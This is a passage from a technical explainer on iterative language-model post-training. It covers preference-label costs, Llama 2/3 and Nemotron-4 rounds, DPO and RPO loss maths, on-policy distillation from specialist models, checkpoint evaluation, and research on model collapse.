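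Care may matter more than whether a person or a model does the labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and tested several ways of checking them. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. Having model judges filter additional pairs raised the score by only 0.1. They then compared three ways for people to do the checking:

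| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from basic human labelling could therefore be chance, as could the 0.1-point gain from model judges. The clear improvement came when people looked up facts and had code run before deciding. They used AI models to help, but weren't allowed to let the models decide.

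Model judges also did better when Liu and colleagues showed them similar pairs that people had already labelled, which raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with unguided judging. A small set of careful human labels could therefore guide judgements on a much larger set. The team eventually kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If models label most pairs well, a team can save its annotators for the others. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

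1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and compares its scores for the two answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o chose scores much higher, the label is probably right. If it scores about the same or lower, the label is doubtful.
3. Labels that the reward model strongly contradicts are probably backwards, so the team flips them. People relabel the next most doubtful pairs.
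4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy model labels. It repeats each human label four times so that the model labels don't swamp it.
5. After several repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

People relabelled 6% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 7% of TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early work. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. Relabelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. In a separate test, repeating the process five times without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the improvement depended on new information from people.

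The team then used each set of labels for DPO, and a model judge compared the results with the SFT model's answers:

| Source of the labels | Wins on HH-RLHF | Wins on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people relabelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people relabelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels seem to beat fully human ones, but Xu and colleagues simulated the human annotators. The simulation used the datasets' existing labels, with those that contradicted a reward model's predictions flipped (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). Some of the "human" labels therefore came from a reward model, which may make them easy for another reward model to predict. With the original human labels, the win rates were 51.0% and 59.4%, hardly better than with GPT-4o's labels.

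HH-RLHF's original labels may be fairly easy to match. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes labelling the dataset's pairs with a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. In a small test with human judges, a model trained on these labels won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels when the training method was IPO. But the original labels did better with DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels.

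Lambert similarly concludes from Xu and colleagues' study and *Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 study by Miranda and colleagues, that it works best to send hard pairs to people and most of the rest to a model. He adds that no one has worked out the right balance across all kinds of task. The case for choosing pairs carefully seems solid, but the 6–7% figure could be quite different with real annotators.

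### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues put the prices at 67 cents for a person and 6 cents for GPT-4. Human labels have thus gone from about 11 times the price of model labels to at least 100 times, largely because models have become cheaper while wages have stayed roughly flat.

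Version (c) of the claim concerns improvement per dollar, though, so a label's effect on the model matters as well as its price. On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels worked almost as well as the corrected human ones for a hundredth of the price or less. On HH-RLHF, they produced a model no better than the SFT model it started from. Having people relabel 6% of that dataset's 161,000 pairs would take about 9,700 labels and cost $9,700 to $97,000 at Lambert's prices. Labelling all of it by hand would cost at least $161,000. The mixed approach looks like the best value there, if the simulated result holds in practice.

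Written answers cost more than comparisons, so using a model instead of annotators saves even more money on instruction data than on preference labels. This supports version (c) for ordinary prompts, where a model's answers are at least close to an annotator's in quality.

Lambert estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference labels. This seems plausible, because at $10 each that money would buy one to two million labels, and Meta had already collected over a million for Llama 2.

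Expert judgements cost far more. GDPval's graders needed 109 minutes for a new task, which would cost $109 at an assumed $60 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 such judgements would cost nearly $11 million.

### What developers still want from people

Expert time is more affordable when the work can be reused. An expert can write a rubric for what a good answer should contain, as experts did for AdvancedIF, and a model can then apply it to thousands of attempts.

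Developers can also reuse tasks, such as those that professionals supplied for GDPval or the work sessions that DeepSeek turned into training environments. Like prompts, these tasks remain useful when the model improves.

Companies also still use ordinary preference labels. But Lambert suspects that some of the competitive advantage leading companies see in them comes from the prompts, or from signals that users give without being asked. If so, a company could replace its annotators' labels with a model's and keep much of the advantage.

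This spending neither contradicts nor supports Lambert's claim about instruction data. Developers would need people to find out what people want even if models wrote better answers than any person could, and a company might stop buying written answers simply to save money. Demand for expert rubrics does suggest that models can't yet reliably identify what a good answer needs in every field, which means they will sometimes write bad ones. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a developer getting a better model by training on full answers that it paid specialists to write, for problems its best model had already attempted.

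## Updating the checkpoint and starting the next round

Once a team has its prompts, filtered answers and preference labels, it must either train the last round's checkpoint further or go back to the pre-trained model and train that on the better data.

Training the checkpoint further takes less data, because the data only has to teach what is new. But the checkpoint keeps its bad habits along with its skills, and each extra stage can damage skills that the new data doesn't cover. Restarting from the pre-trained model removes that damage, but then the data has to cover every skill the model needs. Suppose the last checkpoint gives good career advice and the new training set contains only mathematics. The checkpoint will probably still give decent advice after further training, but a restarted model may continue a career prompt with another request, as a pre-trained model does.

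Restarting also lets a team switch to a better pre-trained model, which may help more than a round of better data. This is what Lambert meant by "starting over".

### Llama 2: five versions from one base model

Meta's team made five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model, starting each one from the base model. Annotators delivered preferences in weekly batches. The team needed comparisons of the newest version's answers before training the next version, because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on kinds of answers that weren't in its training data. With each batch, the team retrained the reward model, sampled new answers from the latest chat model, kept the best by rejection sampling and fine-tuned on them.

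Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated answers. Meta's team trained the smaller models on selected samples of those answers, so only the smaller models learned from a stronger one. The team did not measure how much this helped.

For the first four versions, rejection sampling was the only method. After that, the team added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint. Rejection sampling draws all its answers from one fixed model. With PPO, the model writes one answer per prompt, the team updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next batch. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

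$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the rescaled score from the reward model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before PPO. The penalty $\beta$ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Training ran for 200 to 400 steps at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours.

Version 3 showed the risk of restarting. The team trained it only on samples from version 2, and although it was better overall, it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. This makes sense if the base model learns to rhyme in chat mainly from the selected samples and version 2's samples contained few good rhymes. From then on, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and improved the model considerably. The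 team had noticed the weaker rhyming by reading poems rather than from a test score.

The sampling temperature also needs to be checked in each round. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers from Llama 2 was 1.2 to 1.3, and its developers had to readjust it as the model changed. If a team keeps its old setting, its 30 answers may be too similar for selecting among them to help much.

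### Llama 3: six rounds with DPO

For Llama 3, Meta's team ran six rounds, each time fine-tuning pre-trained checkpoints on data sampled from the latest chat models. The team trained the reward model on all its preference data but used mainly the newest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO). Old comparisons are still useful to a reward model because the better answer in each pair is still better. DPO changes the probabilities of the answers in each pair, so it works better with answers the current model might write.

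DPO starts from the same trade-off between reward and drift as PPO. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, the model that strikes the best balance gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

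$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the gap between the chosen answer's reward and the rejected one's. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

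where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The team can therefore train the chat model directly on the pairs, as though it were its own reward model.

Meta's team set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to $10^{-5}$. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so the implied probability of preferring the chosen answer is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer 20 times as probable and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, the gap is $0.1 \times \log 400$, or about 0.6, which gives an implied probability of 65% and a loss of 0.44. Making a 300-token answer 20 times as probable means raising the probability of each token by only about 1%.

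The loss would be the same if the chosen answer became half as probable and the rejected one 800 times less probable. So DPO can lower its loss while making good answers less likely. NVIDIA's team saw this with Nemotron-4, where the probabilities of both answers fell steadily as the gap between them widened. To counter this, NVIDIA and Meta both added an SFT loss on the chosen answer, which Meta gave a weight of 0.2.

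Meta's team also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. When they were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The team had tried PPO as well, but DPO needed less computation for large models and worked better, especially for following instructions.

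Finally, Meta's team averaged the weights of models from several experiments at each stage, including reward modeling, SFT and DPO. The experiments used different versions of the data or different settings. Averaging dilutes any quirk that comes from one model's dataset and keeps what the models have in common. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The team did not publish a comparison with and without averaging.

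### Nemotron-4: the student becomes the next teacher

NVIDIA began making chat data for Nemotron-4 while still pre-training it. The team fine-tuned an intermediate checkpoint of the base model on Mixtral's answers, then fine-tuned a later checkpoint on answers from the resulting chat model.

This is restarting in its purest form, since the only thing that passed from one cycle to the next was data. It is also the basis for NVIDIA's finding that a teacher sets no ceiling on its student. But the base model improved between the cycles too, and *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* has no scores that separate its effect from that of the better data. Measuring the two effects would take four training runs, with results something like these invented ones:

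| | Data from the first teacher | Data from the second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier base model | 60 | 63 |
| Later base model | 68 | 72 |

Anyone who compared only the first and last models would see a 12-point gain and might credit all of it to the better data. In this example, the new data adds 3 or 4 points and the new base model adds 8 or 9. If NVIDIA's numbers looked like this, its finding would mainly show that a weak teacher can bring out the skills of a strong base model. It wouldn't show that a model can keep improving by rewriting its own training data.

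For preference training, NVIDIA's team no longer restarted at each step. It applied DPO to the fine-tuned model, then ran three passes of its own method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), each starting from the latest checkpoint. DPO trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider and wider margin, however similar they are in quality. RPO trains it toward a margin that matches the difference in their reward scores. A score difference of 0.2 gives a target of 55% implied preference for the chosen answer, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. This keeps the model from unlearning a rejected answer that was nearly as good as the chosen one.

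The scores after each stage were:

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO, pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

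The first pass of RPO produced most of the improvement, as the first round did for Singh and colleagues' PaLM 2 models. The HumanEval programming score fell by 4.2 points during general SFT, although the team had kept 2% of the coding examples in the mix to prevent forgetting. That is a loss of seven of the benchmark's 164 problems, so it could be partly chance.

### DeepSeek-R1: saving what reinforcement learning finds

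The long runs of reinforcement learning at the centre of the 2025 recipes are expensive, and restarting from the pre-trained model would throw their results away. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has a way round this, which Interconnects sets out in stages:

1. Apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero.
2. Sample answers from R1-Zero, filter them, and use them for a first round of SFT on the model that will become R1.
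3. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning problems.
4. Sample answers from the improved model, keep the good ones by rejection sampling, and use them for another round of SFT, together with examples that don't involve reasoning.
5. Finish with more reinforcement learning, then train smaller models on the result.

Reinforcement learning finds ways of solving problems that the model seldom used before, and the SFT stages turn these methods into data that another model can learn from. SFT has a different job here than it did in InstructGPT. It gives reinforcement learning a good starting point and consolidates what the last run found, and the model itself writes the answers for both purposes. Finbarr Timbers, Lambert's guest, added that DPO has mostly disappeared from the leading recipes since R1, and that preferences now enter through the reward instead. Ai2's OLMo 3 is an exception.

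By December 2025, DeepSeek had trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3.2, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and then trained that model in a single reinforcement learning run that mixed all the tasks.

### Merging specialists

A mixed run tends to improve some skills at the expense of others. It also forces everyone to work on the same model at the same time, whereas separate teams can train a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist in parallel. The specialists' skills then have to be combined in one model. In January 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced a method for this in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe using it with more than ten specialists each.

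The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student answers a prompt, and the specialist for that subject reads the answer without writing one of its own. At every token, it supplies the probability that it would have given to what the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

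where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the specialist, and $y$ is an answer that the student wrote. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because the average is over the student's choices, not the teacher's.

Suppose an answer to the career prompt has reached "Talk to your", and only three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Student | Specialist | Log of specialist ÷ student |
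|---|---|---|---|
| manager | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| colleague | 30% | 69% | +0.83 |
| cat | 10% | 1% | −2.30 |

The last column is the reward for writing each token. If the student writes "colleague", training makes that token more probable next time, and if it writes "cat", training makes it much less probable. Averaged over how often the student picks each token, the reward is

$$0.6(-0.69) + 0.3(0.83) + 0.1(-2.30) \approx -0.40$$

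so the divergence is 0.40 nats. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

In fine-tuning on stored answers, the student learns to reproduce the specialist's "Talk to your colleague" and the rest of the advice. It never practises continuing from "Talk to your cat", because the specialist almost never writes that, so it has no training in how to recover when it makes this mistake with a real user. With on-policy distillation, the student sometimes writes "cat" during training, and the specialist scores everything that follows. Meta's team gives this as a reason for using the method in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), where a small model learned from a larger one between SFT and reinforcement learning. The extra stage consistently led to better results after reinforcement learning.

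The two methods also lead to different compromises when a student can't match its teacher exactly. Suppose the specialist gives "manager" and "colleague" 49.5% each and "cat" 1%. One student writes "manager" 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, while another picks all three equally often. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for the narrow student and 0.91 for the indiscriminate one, so on-policy distillation favours the narrow student. SFT on the specialist's answers minimises the forward divergence, which is 1.59 for the narrow student and 0.36 for the indiscriminate one, so it favours the indiscriminate student, even though that student writes "cat" a third of the time. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, counts the narrowness as an advantage because it concentrates the student on what the teachers are most confident about. That seems right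 for mathematics, but for career advice it could mean that everyone gets the same few ideas. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise in which the student still writes the answers but training uses the forward divergence.

A developer needs the teacher's token probabilities for all this, so the teacher has to be one of the developer's own models or an open one, not a closed model that returns only text.

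### Does it beat training on stored answers?

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared ways of combining three skills: mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. They started every method from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On their scale, 0% is that checkpoint and 100% is the level of the three specialists:

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
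| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| One mixed run of reinforcement learning | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the weights | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' stored answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Averaging did badly for a simple reason. If each specialist equals the starting model plus its own change, the average of three is

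$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3)$$

so each change shrinks to a third of its size, and the merged model kept almost exactly a third of the gains. Meta's averaging avoided this problem because the models it combined had all learned much the same skills.

The distilled student's lead over the student trained on stored answers comes almost entirely from software, where it solved 50.4% of tasks and the other solved 45.8%. The two were close in mathematics, and the student trained on stored answers was slightly better at following instructions. This fits the argument about recovering from mistakes, since a software agent takes up to 50 turns and an early error affects all the later ones. It also suggests that for a single answer of a few paragraphs, ordinary instruction data from a good teacher works about as well. The lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain,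 because it was 1.6 points on software, and a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

On-policy distillation was much faster, though. It reached the specialists' level in software after about 30,000 training samples, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more to get close. In distillation, the specialist gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward for the whole answer.

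### Why the specialists should be close relatives

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, the student scored 51.6% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 54.5% before any distillation and 65.3% after learning from the original specialist. In a version of the method that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training broke down and the score fell to 0.4%.

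The original specialist had started from the same checkpoint as the student, so the two models wrote in similar ways. The larger model's initial divergence per token from the student was nearly five times the specialist's. It assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, whether or not the mathematics was right, so the student received mostly negative feedback and little guidance on what to write instead. This resembles Ren and colleagues' finding that students learn more easily from familiar wording, but here unfamiliar wording hurts learning much more.

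NVIDIA's team had the same trouble because its specialists had learned from different SFT data than the student. The team solved this with a brief warm-up that fine-tuned the student on a little of each specialist's data before distillation. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student's score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warm-up and only to 33.0 without it. So some SFT on stored answers seems necessary even in a recipe meant to replace it.

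The team then ran the whole procedure twice, training some new specialists from the improved student in between:

| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), no tools | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

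On Terminal-Bench the student beat its specialist, perhaps because it had also been trained with other specialists. On Humanity's Last Exam it recovered only 17% of the specialist's lead. NVIDIA's team points out that this specialist had been trained on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student had not. A specialist can only score what the student writes, so if the student almost never tries the right line of reasoning, the specialist has nothing to reinforce. Rejection sampling has the same weakness.

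Ma and colleagues also tried a second round, with new specialists for mathematics and instructions, and the student rose from 94% to 99% of the original specialists' gains. Repeating the cycle therefore still works with these methods, though neither project ran a third round.

Developers disagree on how much of the specialist's output to use. DeepSeek's team compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, because feedback on one sampled token at a time is noisy and can make training unstable. NVIDIA's team found that matching more of the distribution didn't help and gave worse results on some agent tasks. In Ma and colleagues' test, using 64 tokens gave 91% and using one gave 94%. The best amount may depend on how closely the models are related, since a specialist's full distribution is less informative after text it would never have written.

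### Recipes without a merger of this kind

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes training one model on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. Each stage can erode what the model learned before, so the team finishes with on-policy distillation from the model's own earlier checkpoints. These checkpoints serve as teachers that restore skills the student once had, much as the old samples restored rhyme in Llama 2, rather than as specialists that add new ones.

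Microsoft took a different route with MAI-Thinking-1. According to Interconnects, it trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their stored reasoning, and then continued with more reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) states as a design principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited" through distillation, but this evidently allows a model to inherit from Microsoft's own specialists. The recipe is closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to DeepSeek-V4. In Ma and colleagues' results, SFT on stored answers lost about a third of the software specialist's gains, which suggests why the recipe needs the final reinforcement learning stage.

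In all these recipes, models write most of the instruction data. Xiaomi's own specialist models answered the prompts in its SFT set of several million examples. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's team had GLM-5 write several answers to each chat prompt and kept the one a reward model ranked highest, while DeepSeek models supplied much of the mathematics. Human-written answers still have one clear role. The GLM-5 team includes answers by skilled writers as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because a model that learns only from model output tends towards wordy, formulaic prose. This is an exception to Lambert's claim, and it concerns the kind of writing the career prompt asks for.

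Human preferences play a smaller part than they did in Llama 3. For tasks without checkable answers, DeepSeek's team dropped the conventional reward model and has the model itself judge answers against rubrics. The team says it needs only a small and varied set of human annotations. NVIDIA's chat specialist still goes through several rounds of RLHF, with a reward model that writes out its reasoning and can follow stated principles. After each round, the team looks for weaknesses and collects data to address them. Lambert guesses that most recipes still include some human preference data but that synthetic data now matters much more. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also describes using human preferences in evaluation, to check whether better benchmark scores mean a better experience for users.

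### Deciding whether to accept the new checkpoint

A new checkpoint should be tested on prompts that weren't used to generate data, train the reward model or choose settings. Meta's team set aside 1,000 comparisons from every weekly batch of Llama 2 preferences to test its reward models, and kept separate prompts to test the chat model.

The judge should also be independent of the training. Meta's team used its latest reward model to choose among candidates in each round because this was quick and cheap. By that measure, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT after version 3. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's advantage was smaller, though the final model still won more than 60% of the time. In the human evaluation, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties and preferred ChatGPT in the rest, which is a win rate of about 53% without the ties. The prompts differed,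 so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model trained against a reward model will naturally score well on it. Meta's team therefore also kept a second reward model, trained on public data, to check whether the two scores began to diverge.

Teams need to look at results for each skill separately. Across the 12 tests that Xiaomi reports for MiMo-V2-Flash, distillation raised the average score by almost 3 points, but the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. A team that looked only at the average would have missed this drop, and a company whose users mostly write fiction might have rejected the checkpoint because of it.

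But testing many skills produces false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of showing a false decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Rejecting every checkpoint with a bad result would therefore slow progress by discarding good ones. It is better to repeat the suspicious tests with new prompts to see whether the decline persists.

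To compare the new Llama 2 model with the last version, Meta's team used both to write answers for the next batch of annotations. The annotators were going to compare pairs of answers anyway, so their choices also showed which model was better on prompts that neither had trained on.

Comparing each new checkpoint only with the last one can hide a slow decline. If a skill drops by one point in each of six rounds, a test with 500 questions will probably miss each drop, because its standard error is about 2 points. The total loss of six points should be visible, so a team should also compare every new checkpoint with the best earlier score for each skill.

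When a decline is real, the team can put older samples back into the data and train again, as Meta did, instead of giving up the whole round. With on-policy distillation, it can use a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, which keeps the student's behavior much the same on prompts where no specialist would improve it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes giving such a copy 10% of the training mix, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi used one for MiMo-V2.5. A frozen copy can only protect skills that the student still has, so the team has to notice the decline before making the copy.

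## What goes wrong over repeated rounds and how it shows

A skill that disappears in one round, as Llama 2's rhyming did, is fairly easy to notice and repair. Slower faults are harder to spot. Each round's model writes training data for the next, so a small error can grow from round to round while benchmark scores keep rising.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It occurs when a team trains the first model on real data and each later model only on samples from the one before. The models first lose rare items, and later their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

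The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Draw $n = 100$ numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The usual fit estimates the variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The variance estimate is slightly low because the 100 numbers lie a little closer to their own average, $\bar{x}$, than to the true centre. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% per generation, and about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) is left after 100 generations.

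Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, so it ought to solve the problem. It doesn't. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected estimate in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that is typically about 14% above or below 1, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves only 98% of what was there before. A few runs grow very wide and hold up the average, while a typical run is down to about 36% after 100 generations. (Without the correction, a typical run is down to 13%, well below the 37% average.)

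Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the same narrowing takes about 10,000 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates the speed of forgetting for several simple distributions and also concludes that it takes a long time when there are many samples.

Rare suggestions can disappear much sooner. If one answer in 1,000 suggests a sabbatical to someone bored with their career, a training set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not including that suggestion. The next model can't learn it from that data, though it may still know it from pre-training.

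Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a replacement for the whole dataset, and fine-tuned the next generation on the replacement. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on unseen real text from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on model-written text, lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. The loss was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

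This set-up probably exaggerates the problem because the models generated text with beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation and so drops rare wording even before any training. An RLHF team usually samples with more randomness and filters the outputs.

### Keeping the old data and checking the new

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made one change, adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. When the data was replaced, the error on real stories rose every generation, and by the eighth a model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". The error stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Low-temperature sampling made the models trained on replaced data deteriorate faster, which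 supports the suspicion about beam search.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If the first model's error is $c$, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

Generation $i$ supplies only a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so the noise it adds has its effect on squared error reduced by $1/i^2$. A team could instead throw away the old data but generate a larger set each time, in which case the error grows with the sum of $1/i$:

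| What the team does with old data | Error after 6 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it | 6.0c | 100c | Grows without limit |
| Replaces it with ever larger synthetic sets | 2.5c | 5.2c | Grows very slowly, without limit |
| Keeps it and adds to it | 1.5c | 1.6c | Levels off below 1.65c |

Two details limit the comfort this offers. Image models still got slowly worse with accumulation, and stopped drawing details such as glasses. And in the regression result the last model is never better than the first, whereas developers repeat rounds in order to improve. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so text doesn't have to be human to anchor the process.)

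Improvement needs a check on the answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out how good the check has to be in a simple case with yes-or-no questions and unlimited data. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are wrong, and the verifier passes a fraction $\phi$ of right answers and $\psi$ of wrong ones. The next model learns the truth if

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

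and learns the exact opposite if $p$ is higher. Rearranged, the condition is $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$, so more than half of the answers that pass must be right. A filter that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones could cope with an 83% error rate. That is far too generous for long answers. Scattered mistakes on yes-or-no questions cancel out, but a pile of half-right proofs doesn't average out to a correct one.

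The team's experiment with a small transformer shows why a verifier helps. The model had learned to calculate eigenvalues from 200,000 examples, and its most probable answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it ranked most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so it often produced a correct answer without ranking it first. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that wrote them, while using a perfect verifier to check the answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

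A second experiment bears on whether model-written answers make better training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 professionally written news summaries, then had it summarise every article. They kept the eighth of its summaries closest to the professionals' own. A model trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. However, the selection relied on comparison with the human summaries, and the score only counts words shared with a human summary.

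When Llama-3 picked the summaries instead, the result was about the same as picking at random, even though Llama-3 was the better summariser. Llama-2's own picks did help. A team should therefore measure how well a judge separates this particular model's good answers from its bad ones, rather than assume that a stronger model will judge them better.

### Whether the worry is outdated

In a 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert called model collapse "overblown", arguing that it happens only in a "contrived setting" where the original data is thrown away. In later slides, he calls it "an outdated worry" and cites the two replies above. He makes this conditional on mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strongly.

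The setting is less contrived for instruction data. Developers often discard all the old answers when a better model arrives and keep only the prompts, and one version of Llama 2 was trained only on the previous version's samples. Developers are protected by their filters, by the human text the base model learned from, and by stopping after a handful of rounds.

The risk of collapse depends heavily on the number of rounds. *Position* (2025) considers a simple model with $N$ possible outcomes and $D$ samples per generation. If all outcomes start equally likely, total collapse takes around $D \log N$ generations. With a million samples per generation and 1,000 possible outcomes, that is about 7 million generations, whereas Llama 3 had six. Taken at face value, this estimate makes total collapse "virtually no present threat", although rare outcomes disappear much sooner.

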